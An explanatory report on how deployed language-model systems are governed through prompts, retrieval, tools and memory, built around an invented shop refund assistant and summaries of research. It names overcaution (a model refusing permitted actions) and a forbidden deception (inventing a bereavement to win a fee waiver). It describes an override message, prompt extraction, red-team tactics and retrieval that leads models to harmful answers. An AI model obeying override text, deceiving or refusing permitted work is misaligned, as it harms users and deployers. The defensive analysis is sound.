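# Governing deployed language model systems: prompts, retrieval, tools and memory as well as weights

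## The parts of a deployed language model system

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned during training, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. People rarely use a model by itself. The assistant on a company's website, or the agent that edits a programmer's files, is a composed system, which combines a model with instructions, documents, software functions, stored notes and the ordinary code that connects them. Two composed systems with identical weights can behave quite differently.

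A model's context is the text it receives when it produces its next output. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the provider or the deployer places before the user's messages. The provider is the company that supplies the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the deployer is the organisation that puts a system built on it into use. Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the context. A tool is a function that the model can call to look something up or take an action, such as sending an email. Memory is information that the system stores outside the weights and brings back into later contexts. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the code around the model that builds its context, runs its tools and checks its actions. A configuration is the exact set of versions and settings of all these parts at a given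 time.

Sources differ on which parts they list. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists only a model, tools and instructions, and treats document search as a tool. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) give the harness a much larger place. They describe a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness, and argue that thinking of it as a model with extras attached misidentifies the source of its reliability. The longer list is more useful for governance because different people control different items on it.

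### One request, step by step

An online kitchen equipment shop might have an assistant on its website that can refund up to $100 on its own but needs a person's approval for anything more. This example is invented but ordinary. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide gives refunds for lost orders as an example of what a tool can do, and the company's guide to agents lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person until the agent has proved reliable.

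A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Before the model produces anything, the harness assembles the context. It starts with the shop's system prompt and adds descriptions of three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and ask a supervisor. Next come a stored note that this customer prefers email, a passage on damaged goods from the shop's returns manual, and finally the customer's message. All of this has to fit in a limited space, including the tool descriptions, which OpenAI inserts into the system message as text. In longer conversations the harness has to summarise or drop older material to make room.

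The model receives its input as one long sequence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each piece of text to the others, handles the system prompt, the user's text and the retrieved documents as the same kind of input. Markers in the sequence show the source of each passage, and training teaches the model to treat passages from different sources differently, but no partition inside the model separates the shop's instructions from a customer's message.

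Next comes the model's own computation. For the sequence so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A decoding rule picks one token, adds it to the sequence, and the calculation starts again. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability, write this in the standard way as a conditional probability:

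P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The weights fix the function P, and its output is conditioned on everything the harness has assembled. A new line in the prompt or a different page of the manual can therefore change the output without any change to the weights.

In the kettle case, the model's first output is a request, in a set format, to run the order lookup with a particular order number. The customer does not see this request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. The shop's code reads the request, queries the order database and returns the result to the model as new text. The model receives the tool's description and, later, its result, but never its code. A few tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers instead, and the shop's code only reads the results.

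The harness calls the model again with the earlier material plus the order record, which shows that the order was delivered on Tuesday and that the customer paid $64. The model outputs a request for a $64 refund. The harness runs the refund tool, the payment system confirms the refund, and the harness adds the confirmation to the context. On the third call, the model produces plain text telling the customer that the money is on its way. That output contains no tool request, so the loop ends. Commercial harnesses also cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, such a loop can otherwise cycle indefinitely.

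Last, the harness saves a dated note to memory that the kettle was cracked and $64 was refunded. If the customer comes back next month, the harness may put that note into the new context. The conversation itself does not change the weights. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where a product can hold information: the weights, the current context, and external stores such as logs and user profiles. Lin attributes much of the confusion about whether chatbots "remember" people to mixing these up. Information in logs can still reach the weights of a new model if the provider later trains it on them.

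If the customer had asked for a $180 refund on a coffee machine, the model's second call should have been to the supervisor tool. The harness would then pause until a member of staff approved or declined the refund, and the decision would enter the context like any other tool result. How reliably this happens depends largely on where the shop has put its $100 rule.

### Where the rule can go, and who controls each place

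The shop has five candidate places, and it can use several at once.

| Place | What the rule looks like there | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A trained tendency to pass large refunds to a person | The provider; the shop only if it can fine-tune (train further) the model or runs its own copy |
| System prompt | A sentence: refund up to $100, ask a supervisor above that | The shop's developers, or the contractor that built the assistant |
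| Retrieved manual | A paragraph of the returns policy, in the context only when the search finds it | Whoever edits the manual, often someone outside the technical team |
| Memory | A note, for example that a supervisor once allowed this customer $150 | The shop, which sets the rules for writing and deleting notes; customers indirectly, through what they type |
| Tool code | A check in the refund function that rejects more than $100 without an approval | The shop's engineers, or the supplier of the refund software |

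The weights are a poor place to store a shop's refund limit. Changing a single fact there means retraining the model or editing its parameters, which risks side effects elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues add that one set of weights has to serve millions of users with different needs. A provider is unlikely to train in one shop's limit, but training can give the model a general tendency to follow the kind of instructions the shop will write.

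Those instructions are ranked. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users see system prompts, describes a chain of command in which the provider's basic rules come first, the deployer's instructions second and the user's wishes last. The shop can set a limit of $100, but its prompt cannot lift the provider's prohibitions. A customer who types that the limit is now $1,000 should not be able to change it. OpenAI illustrates its section on safeguards with a nearly identical message, which tells the system to ignore everything earlier and refund $1,000.

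The more likely problem with the manual and the memory is drift. If someone in the returns department raises the limit to $150 in the manual and nobody tells the developers, the context will sometimes contain two limits. Memory can add a third. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running deployed assistants safely, says that one advantage of keeping memory outside the weights is that the deployer can correct or delete an item without retraining. The paper also calls for rules on what the system may write to memory, how long it keeps each item and when it deletes it.

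A rule in tool code, unlike a rule in the other four places, does not depend on the model following it. A check in the refund function applies whatever the model outputs. Developers can also limit which values the model supplies. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in values that the program already has, so a refund function might get the order number from the shop's own records instead of from the model.

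Several organisations control the parts listed in the table. In their review, Chaturvedi and colleagues assign training data, base weights and release decisions to the provider. They assign prompts, retrieval, tools and guardrails (the checks on inputs and outputs) to the application developer. The deploying organisation sets policy, allocates roles and decides who may overrule the system. In a small organisation, the same few people may be both developer and deployer, or the developer may be an outside firm that has moved on to other clients. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that none of these parties has a complete view of how the system behaves.

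The shop's control over the system also depends on how it gets its model. If it rents a proprietary model over the internet, it controls the prompt, the rest of the context and the guardrails around each call. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, it does not control the weights, the training data, the timing of model updates or what the provider logs. If it runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, it holds the weights itself and decides when to replace them, but it must also do much of the work that a provider would otherwise do.

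### Behaviour as a function of model, surroundings and setting

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the dependence into a short formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the deployed system's behaviour, which for the shop includes what the assistant tells customers and which refunds go through. M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding, which consists of the prompt, memory, retrieval, tools and user interface, so the last four rows of the table fall under S. C is the deployment context, meaning who the users are, what the task is and how people oversee it. ("Context" here does not mean the text that the model receives.) For the shop, C covers whether customers are mostly honest, whether the goods are kettles or $3,000 ovens, and whether the supervisor handles ten approvals a day or four hundred.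 If the supervisor gets tired and approves everything, B changes even though M and S have not.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate S with a thought experiment from medicine. Two clinics use a model with the same weights to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other wraps the model in a scaffold that makes it ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Only the second system withholds a recommendation when that information is missing. They argue from cases like this that tests of M alone cannot establish B.

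The formula is a way to keep track of what behaviour depends on, but nobody can calculate f. Decoding usually involves chance, so B is better read as a range of behaviours with probabilities than as one fixed response. The terms also overlap a little. Vishwarupe and colleagues count decoding as part of the model, but a deployer can often choose the decoding settings for each request, so for governance it makes more sense to record them under S.

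S changes far more often than M. In the shop, memory changes with almost every conversation and the manual whenever somebody edits it, while a new model arrives perhaps a few times a year. A well-documented real case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users complained in the spring of 2026 that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all of them outside the weights:

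- On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the line came out on April 20.

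S changed six times in under seven weeks, counting the reversals and the fix. The account mentions one new model in that period, Opus 4.7. Developers who called the models through Anthropic's API from their own code were unaffected.

### Three points at which to intervene

An organisation can influence how a composed system behaves at different stages. Training adjusts the weights of M before release or between releases. A pre-deployment benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks scored before release, usually on the model with little around it. It provides evidence about M under those conditions but does not change the system. Deployment-time governance is the set of rules, records, checks and duties that apply to a composed system while people configure and use it. It mainly affects S and C, and the choice of which version of M to run.

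For the refund limit, training might make a model more likely to follow a shop's policies in general, and a benchmark might measure how often it does so across several hundred invented customer-service conversations. Deployment-time governance would cover the shop's record of which prompt, manual and refund code were live on a given day, the check on refunds above $100, the log of what the assistant did, and the name of the person responsible for it.

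Rules about prompts are only one part of governing a deployed language model system. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reports that policymakers have started to treat system-level instructions as something a regulator could inspect and constrain. That approach assumes that the text of a prompt reveals what the system is meant to do, and that a constraint in the text makes the system behave accordingly. According to the paper, the technical evidence does not consistently support the idea that prompts give stable control.

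Deployment-time governance can also include testing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers update hosted models without giving deployers a behavioural specification to test against. It proposes that deployers write their own requirements, with measurable thresholds, and hold back any update that fails them. The shop might require that a new model version ask for approval in all 200 simulated requests for more than $100, with the shop's own prompt, manual and tools in place. The test resembles a benchmark, but it covers the shop's whole configuration, and the shop would rerun it for each new version the provider offered.

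## What training fixes and what a system prompt changes

The $100 limit in the shop's system prompt has an effect only because the provider has trained the model to follow system prompt instructions. A model that has had only its first round of training just continues text. Given the shop's rule and a complaint about a cracked kettle, it might produce a reply from the shop, a second complaint, or a paragraph on consumer law, because all of these follow similar passages in its training data.

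### How training produces default behaviour

That first round, pre-training, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token in a very large collection of text. Providers then train the model on example conversations, and after that on comparisons, in which a person or another model looks at two responses to the same input and picks the better one. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is a widely used way of turning those choices into changes to the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, give its loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one comparison, with input x, preferred response w and rejected response r, it is

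loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p_new(w | x) / p_old(w | x) ) − log( p_new(r | x) / p_old(r | x) ) ] )

Here p_old is the model before this stage and p_new is the model in training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the probabilities have to move to express a preference of a given strength. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of r, with β at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. It keeps falling as the gap widens, but no finite amount of training brings the probability of r to zero.

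The input x can contain a system prompt, so a provider can train the model to rank some instructions above others. In one comparison, x might be a shop's prompt with a $100 limit, followed by a customer's message that the limit is now $1,000. In the preferred response the model asks a supervisor, and in the rejected one it pays out. After many comparisons across different businesses and rules, the model tends to follow the deployer's instruction over the customer's, even for a shop that never appeared in training.

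Training also determines what a model does without instructions. OpenAI's guidance for earlier models had to include an instruction to show their working before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that newer models do this without being told because they learned it through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs).

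### The ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow it and tests whether they do. The current version is dated October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) dates the previous one to August 18, only ten weeks earlier. The new text groups the guidance under five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made this change because models increasingly face situations their instructions do not address.

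The chain of command itself hardly changed. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions line by line and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". It works roughly like this:

| Level | What sits there | What can displace it |
|---|---|---|
| Root and system | OpenAI's hard rules, such as refusing to help make a bomb; root rules come only from the Spec | Nothing that a developer or user writes |
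| Developer | The deployer's instructions, such as the shop's refund limit | OpenAI's hard rules |
| User | The user's requests, and defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity | Any higher level; the defaults also give way to an explicit instruction from the user |
| Guideline | Weak defaults, such as tone and format | Any of the above, or just hints in the conversation |

The names can mislead. OpenAI reserves its "system" level for itself, so the shop's system prompt counts as a developer instruction.

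Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports several worked examples from the October text, some of them close to the shop's problem. In one, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and it has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another, a user gives standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000, but the model should still stop if the bank details look doubtful.

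When two instructions have equal rank, the model follows the later one. If a user asks it to block impulsive orders of sweets and later asks for a chocolate cake, it checks with them first and orders the cake once they confirm. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. Customers can likewise change a spending limit they set themselves, so a deployer who needs a limit that customers can't lift has to set it at the developer level or outside the model.

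The October revision also moved the rule on controlling the side effects of actions from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. Deployers had no say in this change, although it directly affects agents that delete files or send money.

All of this describes intended behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI said in October its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The company's March account lists four causes of such gaps. Training can lag behind the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. It can accidentally teach something contrary to the Spec, and it cannot cover every situation that arises among so many users. A model can also give the right answer in training for the wrong reason.

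The last of these is the hardest for a deployer to notice. Suppose most of the large refund requests in a model's training happened to come from angry customers. The model might then pass angry requests to a supervisor and approve polite ones, and a test containing only angry requests would show perfect compliance.

### Why a prompt shifts probabilities without ruling anything out

When the harness puts the shop's rule into the context, it changes the input to a fixed function. For a $180 refund, the quantity of interest is the odds

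P(pay at once | prompt, message) / P(ask a supervisor | prompt, message)

A clear rule and good training can make the odds of a forbidden refund very small but not zero, because the last step of the model's calculation gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability. Many decoding rules discard the least likely tokens, but they do so regardless of whether those tokens lead to a forbidden refund. A developer can also have the system always pick the most likely token, which removes chance, but a differently worded message can still make a token that leads to the refund the most likely one.

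Small probabilities add up over many requests. If the assistant wrongly pays one in a thousand requests for a large refund, and the shop gets 5,000 such requests a year, the shop should expect about five wrong payments a year. The chance of a year without one is 0.999 to the power 5,000, or about 0.7%. This treats the requests as independent, which is optimistic, since a customer who finds a wording that works can reuse it and tell others.

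A rule in the prompt may still be worth having. If the assistant would otherwise pay 300 large refunds in a thousand without asking, a sentence that reduces that number to one prevents nearly all the losses, and the shop can write it in a minute. Whether one failure in a thousand is tolerable depends on the harm. It might be tolerable for kettle refunds, but probably not for advice on drug doses.

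### What 287 papers claim for system-level instructions

The research on prompts is extensive and contradictory. In *Prompt Governance?*, a paper for the FAccT conference in June 2026, Anna Neumann, Holli Sargeant and Jatinder Singh reviewed what researchers say system-level instructions can achieve. They searched the Scopus database for work from 2022 to 2025 and found 923 records. They screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287. They then extracted claims from these papers and recorded the goal each claim concerned and whether instructions were supposed to further or hinder that goal.

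The claims fell under eight goals. Six concern the system's behaviour: alignment with what its stakeholders want, accessibility to people without technical training, adaptability to new uses, performance, stability and security. The other two concern the prompt as a document: implementation (how to write and maintain it) and auditability (whether anyone can inspect and evaluate it).

Several alignment studies found that stating values explicitly made unsafe outputs less frequent, and that stating priorities helped models settle conflicts between values. Deployers could make these changes without retraining. Other studies found that models followed built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than user-defined values, and that some models stayed unsafe for particular uses despite explicit safety directives. This pattern would make sense if prompts work best when they ask for behavior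 that training has already encouraged. For example, a shop's model has had far more training in being polite than in applying an unusual rule about oven refunds.

The evidence on stability is also split. Some researchers report that explicit priorities and layered instructions kept behaviour consistent across subjects and over longer conversations. Others measured only moderate accuracy when instructions conflicted, and in some tests models followed the lower-ranked instruction more reliably than the higher-ranked one. Reordering the instructions, adding more, or putting certain social cues in the user's message could change the outcome.

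Defensive prompts blocked a significant share of malicious inputs and made models less likely to reveal their instructions. But a malicious deployer can also write a system prompt that unlocks harmful behaviour, and researchers extracted hidden prompts at consistently high rates across models and methods. The kitchen shop loses little if a customer reads its $100 limit, but it should keep passwords and unpublished discount codes out of the prompt.

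Prompts can be hard to audit, even though anyone can read them. Some papers propose standard evaluations, expert review and documentation that links prompts to decisions. But a prompt's effect often varies with the model, the subject and small changes of wording, so an audit of one combination may not apply to another. Frequent edits also make it hard to tell later which version was live at a given time. Both problems matter for regulators who hope to govern systems by inspecting their prompts.

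The review maps claims and does not pool measurements, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect of a typical prompt is. Most of the models behind it are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Some of the contradictions are less serious than they look, because one study can find fewer unsafe outputs on average while another finds a rule broken under pressure, and both can be right. A deployer has to know whether its own risk depends on the average rate of unsafe outputs or on whether a rule holds under pressure.

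### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Anthropic added a one-line limit on reply length to Claude Code's prompt, which lowered its score on one test by 3%. Two prompt edits to Grok, the assistant that xAI runs on the social network X, had much more severe effects.

Early on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt on X without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a public statement the next day, xAI described a change only to the prompt. It said the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts and promised stricter checks on edits and a 24-hour monitoring team.

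In the second case, on July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. xAI apologized a few days later and traced the posts to an update in the code that feeds the bot, which it described as independent of the language model. The update unintentionally added old instructions to the prompt, including instructions not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering. During the roughly 16 hours the update was live, Grok gave extremist replies to extremist posts.

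So the fault was in the code, and it took effect through the prompt and users' posts. Anyone reviewing only the prompt xAI intended to run would have missed it. The weights mattered too, since the appended lines did not mention Jews or Hitler and a model with different training might have responded differently. Both accounts come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming something other than its model.

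OpenAI has publicly committed in its Model Spec never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The commitment binds OpenAI's staff, and whether they keep it depends on who can edit the prompt and who checks the edits.

### Writing governance into the prompt

If one sentence shifts behaviour a little, a long, carefully organised set of rules might shift it more. Mohan, Nambiar and Janardhan (2026) tested this in *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)* with a system prompt of 150 controls. Each control includes an objective, the behaviour that would satisfy it and a way to measure it. The paper links the controls to provisions of the EU AI Act and other standards so that a company could cite them when showing compliance.

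To generate test cases, they had an attacking model, Claude 3 Haiku, hold five-turn conversations with the target models. It tried to draw out bad behaviour in 30 areas of risk, from invented citations to leaks of personal data. It used five strategies, such as role play and posing as an authority, and the best attacks became a set of 260 prompts. Three models from different providers then judged each response by majority vote. The main measure was the share of responses that the judges marked as exposing a risk:

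| System prompt | Risky responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.19% |
| Generic ("be safe, factual, polite") | 7.15% |
| All 150 controls | 4.55% |

The full set of controls cut the rate by 2.64 percentage points, or about 37%, while the generic prompt left it almost unchanged. The controls outperformed the generic prompt most on overconfidence, invented citations and logical inconsistency. The two did about equally well on jailbreaking and social engineering, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to the models' existing safety training. The controls made scores worse in a few areas. The rate rose only slightly, to 4.83%, when the researchers put an instruction to override the controls before the controls themselves.

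That reduction is useful if it holds up, but the test leaves a good deal of doubt. On 260 prompts, 2.64 points is about seven responses per full run. No human reviewers checked the judging models' verdicts, and the authors acknowledge that these models may favour text that resembles the controls. A three-adjective prompt is also a weak comparison. The experiment does not rule out that a page of ordinary, specific advice about citations and uncertainty would have done as well as 150 numbered controls. Mohan, the lead author, founded the company Yonih Ventures, and the control set bears his name.

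Average scores for following the controls rose only from 8.6 to 8.7 out of 10 when the controls were supplied. Without them, the models already did most of what the controls describe, so most of that behaviour came from training.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Governable Individuals*, which tested whether a model can learn one operator's particular rule and apply it to new cases. They taught such rules to three small open models, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and tested them on unseen items drawn from 14 scenarios. As a control, they also taught the models a shuffled rule with no usable content. The real rule did little or no better than the shuffled one. In Mistral, the most favourable case, the real rule led to fewer violations than the other cues the researchers tried, but also to the most refusals of permitted actions. Mistral had learned caution instead of the rule,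 which did no better than a general cue to be careful once the researchers counted those refusals.

The rule had no measurable effect on two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because both made sensible choices without it. But a test that a model passes without the rule cannot show whether the model would follow the rule. Testing an arbitrary limit would be more informative, because a model could not infer from good sense alone that this shop's threshold is $100 and not $150. Qin and colleagues also disclose that they built a system of the kind they recommend, which enforces rules outside the model.

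### Training the assembled system

A provider or a well-equipped deployer could instead train the parts together. SysDPO, a method from Wang and colleagues, extends DPO from one model to a system of several. Their motivating example is a request for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier. GPT-4 wrote reasonable captions and the image generator DALL-E drew each one accurately, but in one attempt the three pictures together showed no clear progression.

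SysDPO represents the system as a diagram of steps joined by arrows, with no loops. Each step depends only on the steps that feed into it, so the probability of a whole run is a product:

P(captions, images | request) = P(captions | request) × P(image 1 | caption 1) × P(image 2 | caption 2) × P(image 3 | caption 3)

The language model supplies the first factor in this product and the image model supplies the rest. SysDPO uses the product in the DPO loss in place of the probability of a single response. A preference between two finished sets of pictures can then be used to adjust the weights of both models, although only text passes between them. Nobody has to decide which model caused a poor result. Image models of this type do not give an exact probability for a picture, so the researchers minimised an upper bound on the loss instead.

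For the pictures, a separate program scored how strongly each one showed the requested quality. With scores a₁, a₂ and a₃, the quality of a sequence was

q = −( a₁ − a₃ + | a₂ − (a₁ + a₃)/2 | )

An even rise such as 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 scores 0.6, while an uneven rise such as 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 scores 0.4. Reversing the even rise to 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 gives −0.6. Wang and colleagues built 6,000 comparisons from these scores and used several methods to train the two models, Llama-3-8B and Stable Diffusion.

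| Arrangement | Sequences in the right order |
|---|---|
| Before joint training | 32% |
| Only the image model trained | 38% |
| Only the language model trained | 65% |
| No training, best of four attempts | 67% |
| Both trained together | 73% |

Most of the gain came from the language model, which writes the captions that the image model has to follow. Generating four sequences and keeping the best did nearly as well without changing any weights, although the selection used the same scoring program as the test.

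The second experiment used two small language models, one drafting an answer and the other revising it. An automatic judge compared the results with the preferred answers in an existing dataset. The system won 12.8% of these comparisons with prompting alone, 16.6% when the researchers trained each model separately and 19.8% when they trained them together. The evaluation had only 193 questions, so joint training won about six more comparisons than separate training.

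Both experiments measured how well the parts worked together on a task. Neither tested whether a system followed a deployer's rules, and neither replaced a part after training. Joint training fits the language model's captions to one image model. The mathematics suggests that replacing that image model would change the last three factors in the product, while the language model would still produce captions fitted to the old one. Those captions might still work, particularly if the two image models are similar, but the paper's proof that SysDPO reaches the preferred behaviour covers only the system as trained and assumes unlimited preference data.

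How much work has to be redone depends on the change. If a new part has the same role as the one it replaces, the old comparisons may still be useful. Wang and colleagues made their training images with one version of Stable Diffusion and used them to train another. Adding a step, such as a model that checks each caption, creates intermediate outputs that the old data doesn't contain, so training on recorded intermediate outputs requires new comparisons. A second version of SysDPO needs only requests and ranked final answers because it generates the intermediate outputs itself, but the models must still be retrained. For the two small language models, training took about 30 hours on one high-end processor.

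The kitchen shop could not do this with a rented model because it cannot change the model's weights. The payment system and the returns manual have no weights to train. The assistant also calls tools in a loop until it has finished, which does not fit a fixed diagram without loops, a limit that Wang and colleagues leave to future work. A prompt is much easier to carry over when the provider replaces the model, since the shop can copy the text in seconds, though the new model may respond to it differently.

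## Retrieval and tools

A system prompt stays the same until somebody edits it. Retrieved passages and tool results change from one request to the next, and the people who write them may never have seen the prompt.

### How a passage reaches the context

Researchers call the usual arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The deployer first cuts its documents into passages. When a question arrives, the harness turns it into a search query, ranks the passages by how well they match, selects the best few and inserts them into the context with an instruction on how to use them. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write this as

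r = G( i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q )

G is the language model and r is its response. The input consists of an instruction i, the k best-ranked documents Dₖ and the user's question q. The symbol ⊕ stands for the template that joins them. Without retrieval, the response is G( i′ ⊕ q ), where i′ is a different instruction. Turning retrieval on therefore both adds documents and changes the instruction, which makes experiments on the effects of retrieval harder to interpret.

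Any of these steps can change what the assistant does. Suppose one paragraph of the kitchen shop's returns manual provides for a refund on goods damaged in transit, and the next makes an exception for clearance stock. If the manual is split into passages between those two paragraphs, the search may return the refund rule without the exception.

The query and the ranking matter because the customer wrote "cracked" while the manual uses "damaged". BM25, a long-established ranking method, scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so it might miss the right paragraph. A dense retriever compares numerical representations of meaning, so it would probably find the paragraph, but it might also return a warranty page about cracked glass hobs.

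Selection determines how much of this the model receives. It may get only the promise if k is 1, and may also get last year's version of the policy if k is 5. At insertion, the instruction might limit the model to the documents or allow it to add what it learned in training.

Retrieved text can also contain instructions that the model may follow, whether somebody planted them or a colleague wrote them for human staff. An and colleagues instead examined what happens when nobody has tampered with the documents.

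### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

An and colleagues tested whether a model that answers from trusted documents is safer than one that answers from its weights alone. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, and the right response to every question was to refuse. They split English Wikipedia into about 20 million paragraphs and used a BM25 search to retrieve the top five for each question. The model Llama Guard 2 classified the responses as safe or unsafe.

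Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories in which it failed rose from 7 to all 16. Letting the models use their own knowledge alongside the retrieved documents barely changed the results.

Wikipedia might simply have supplied the harmful answers. To check, the researchers had two models judge the documents, and found at least one unsafe document in only 5.3% of the retrieved sets. They then split the unsafe response rates accordingly. The table gives six of the eleven models:

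| Model | No documents | Documents judged safe | Documents judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents led to unsafe responses much more often than safe ones did, but they were rare. Of Llama-3-8B's 9.2% unsafe response rate, safe sets contributed about 7.5 points (0.947 × 7.9%) and unsafe sets about 1.7 points (0.053 × 31.5%), so roughly four in five unsafe responses followed documents that the judges had passed.

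The researchers also varied the number of documents, nearly all of them harmless. Even a single document significantly changed the models' safety behaviour, and adding more made the models more likely to answer harmful questions.

In a sample of these cases, An and colleagues saw that the model sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading the police. In other cases it added material from its weights, although it had been told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources, but they did not test this.

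Gemma-7B's low rate is misleading, since the model looked safe partly by failing to find relevant information. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%.

### Separating the answer from the topic

In that experiment the search engine decided what each model received, so a page that answered a harmful question could get mixed in with pages that merely shared its subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the search engine and supplied the documents themselves. They asked each of 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

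- no documents;
- one Wikipedia article that contains at least part of the answer;
- articles on the same topic that do not contain the answer;
- unrelated harmless articles, for example on arboretums.

They tested five open models, all fairly small, because the questions would have broken the terms of service of commercial ones. One measure was accuracy, meaning the share of responses that conveyed the specific dangerous information in a reference answer:

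| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These accuracy figures do not measure harm, which three classifiers assessed separately by majority vote. The classifiers flagged fewer responses than the accuracy figures might suggest. For instance, some accurate answers described historical events, and others included a disclaimer that apparently kept the classifiers from flagging them.

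Every model's harm ratings were highest when the documents contained the answer and lowest when the documents were unrelated. With documents on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral fell to roughly their rate without documents or lower. Phi stayed slightly above its very low rate without documents, and only Qwen remained clearly more harmful than it was without them.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used a model to sort refusals by their stated reason, and it agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time. In one example, Phi received a question about causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it declined, saying the request was harmful. With unrelated documents about gardening, it replied that they did not mention the subject. Counting refusals alone would make these responses look equally safe, but the second doesn't show that the model would withhold the information if it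 had it. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common as the documents became less relevant.

The kitchen shop could easily be misled in this way. If a customer asks how to defeat the safety lock on a pressure cooker, the assistant may reply that the manual does not cover it. If somebody later adds the technicians' service guide to the collection, the same assistant might give the procedure.

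### Which explanations hold up

The simplest and best-supported explanation is that models are much more likely to give a harmful answer when the documents they are given contain it. Both studies found this. All five models in the newer study could use documents well, answering 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly when the answer was present, so none of them owed its safety to using documents poorly, as Gemma-7B had.

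A longer context does not seem to make models less safe by itself, since unrelated documents produced the safest behaviour in all five models. More documents did make answers less safe in An and colleagues' experiment, but those documents were mostly relevant, so the cause could have been their subject matter and not their length. The newer test of length is mild, though, so it provides little evidence about a context holding hundreds of pages. In the sample record that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print, the unrelated documents total about 8,000 characters and the documents on the same topic about 34,000.

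In some models, a harmless document on a dangerous topic may release knowledge already in the weights. Qwen's behavior fits this explanation well. In one case, it responded that the documents lacked the information, then supplied a procedure anyway. When the documents were unrelated, it responded only that they lacked the information. But most of the other models did not behave like this, so the effect can't be a general property of retrieval.

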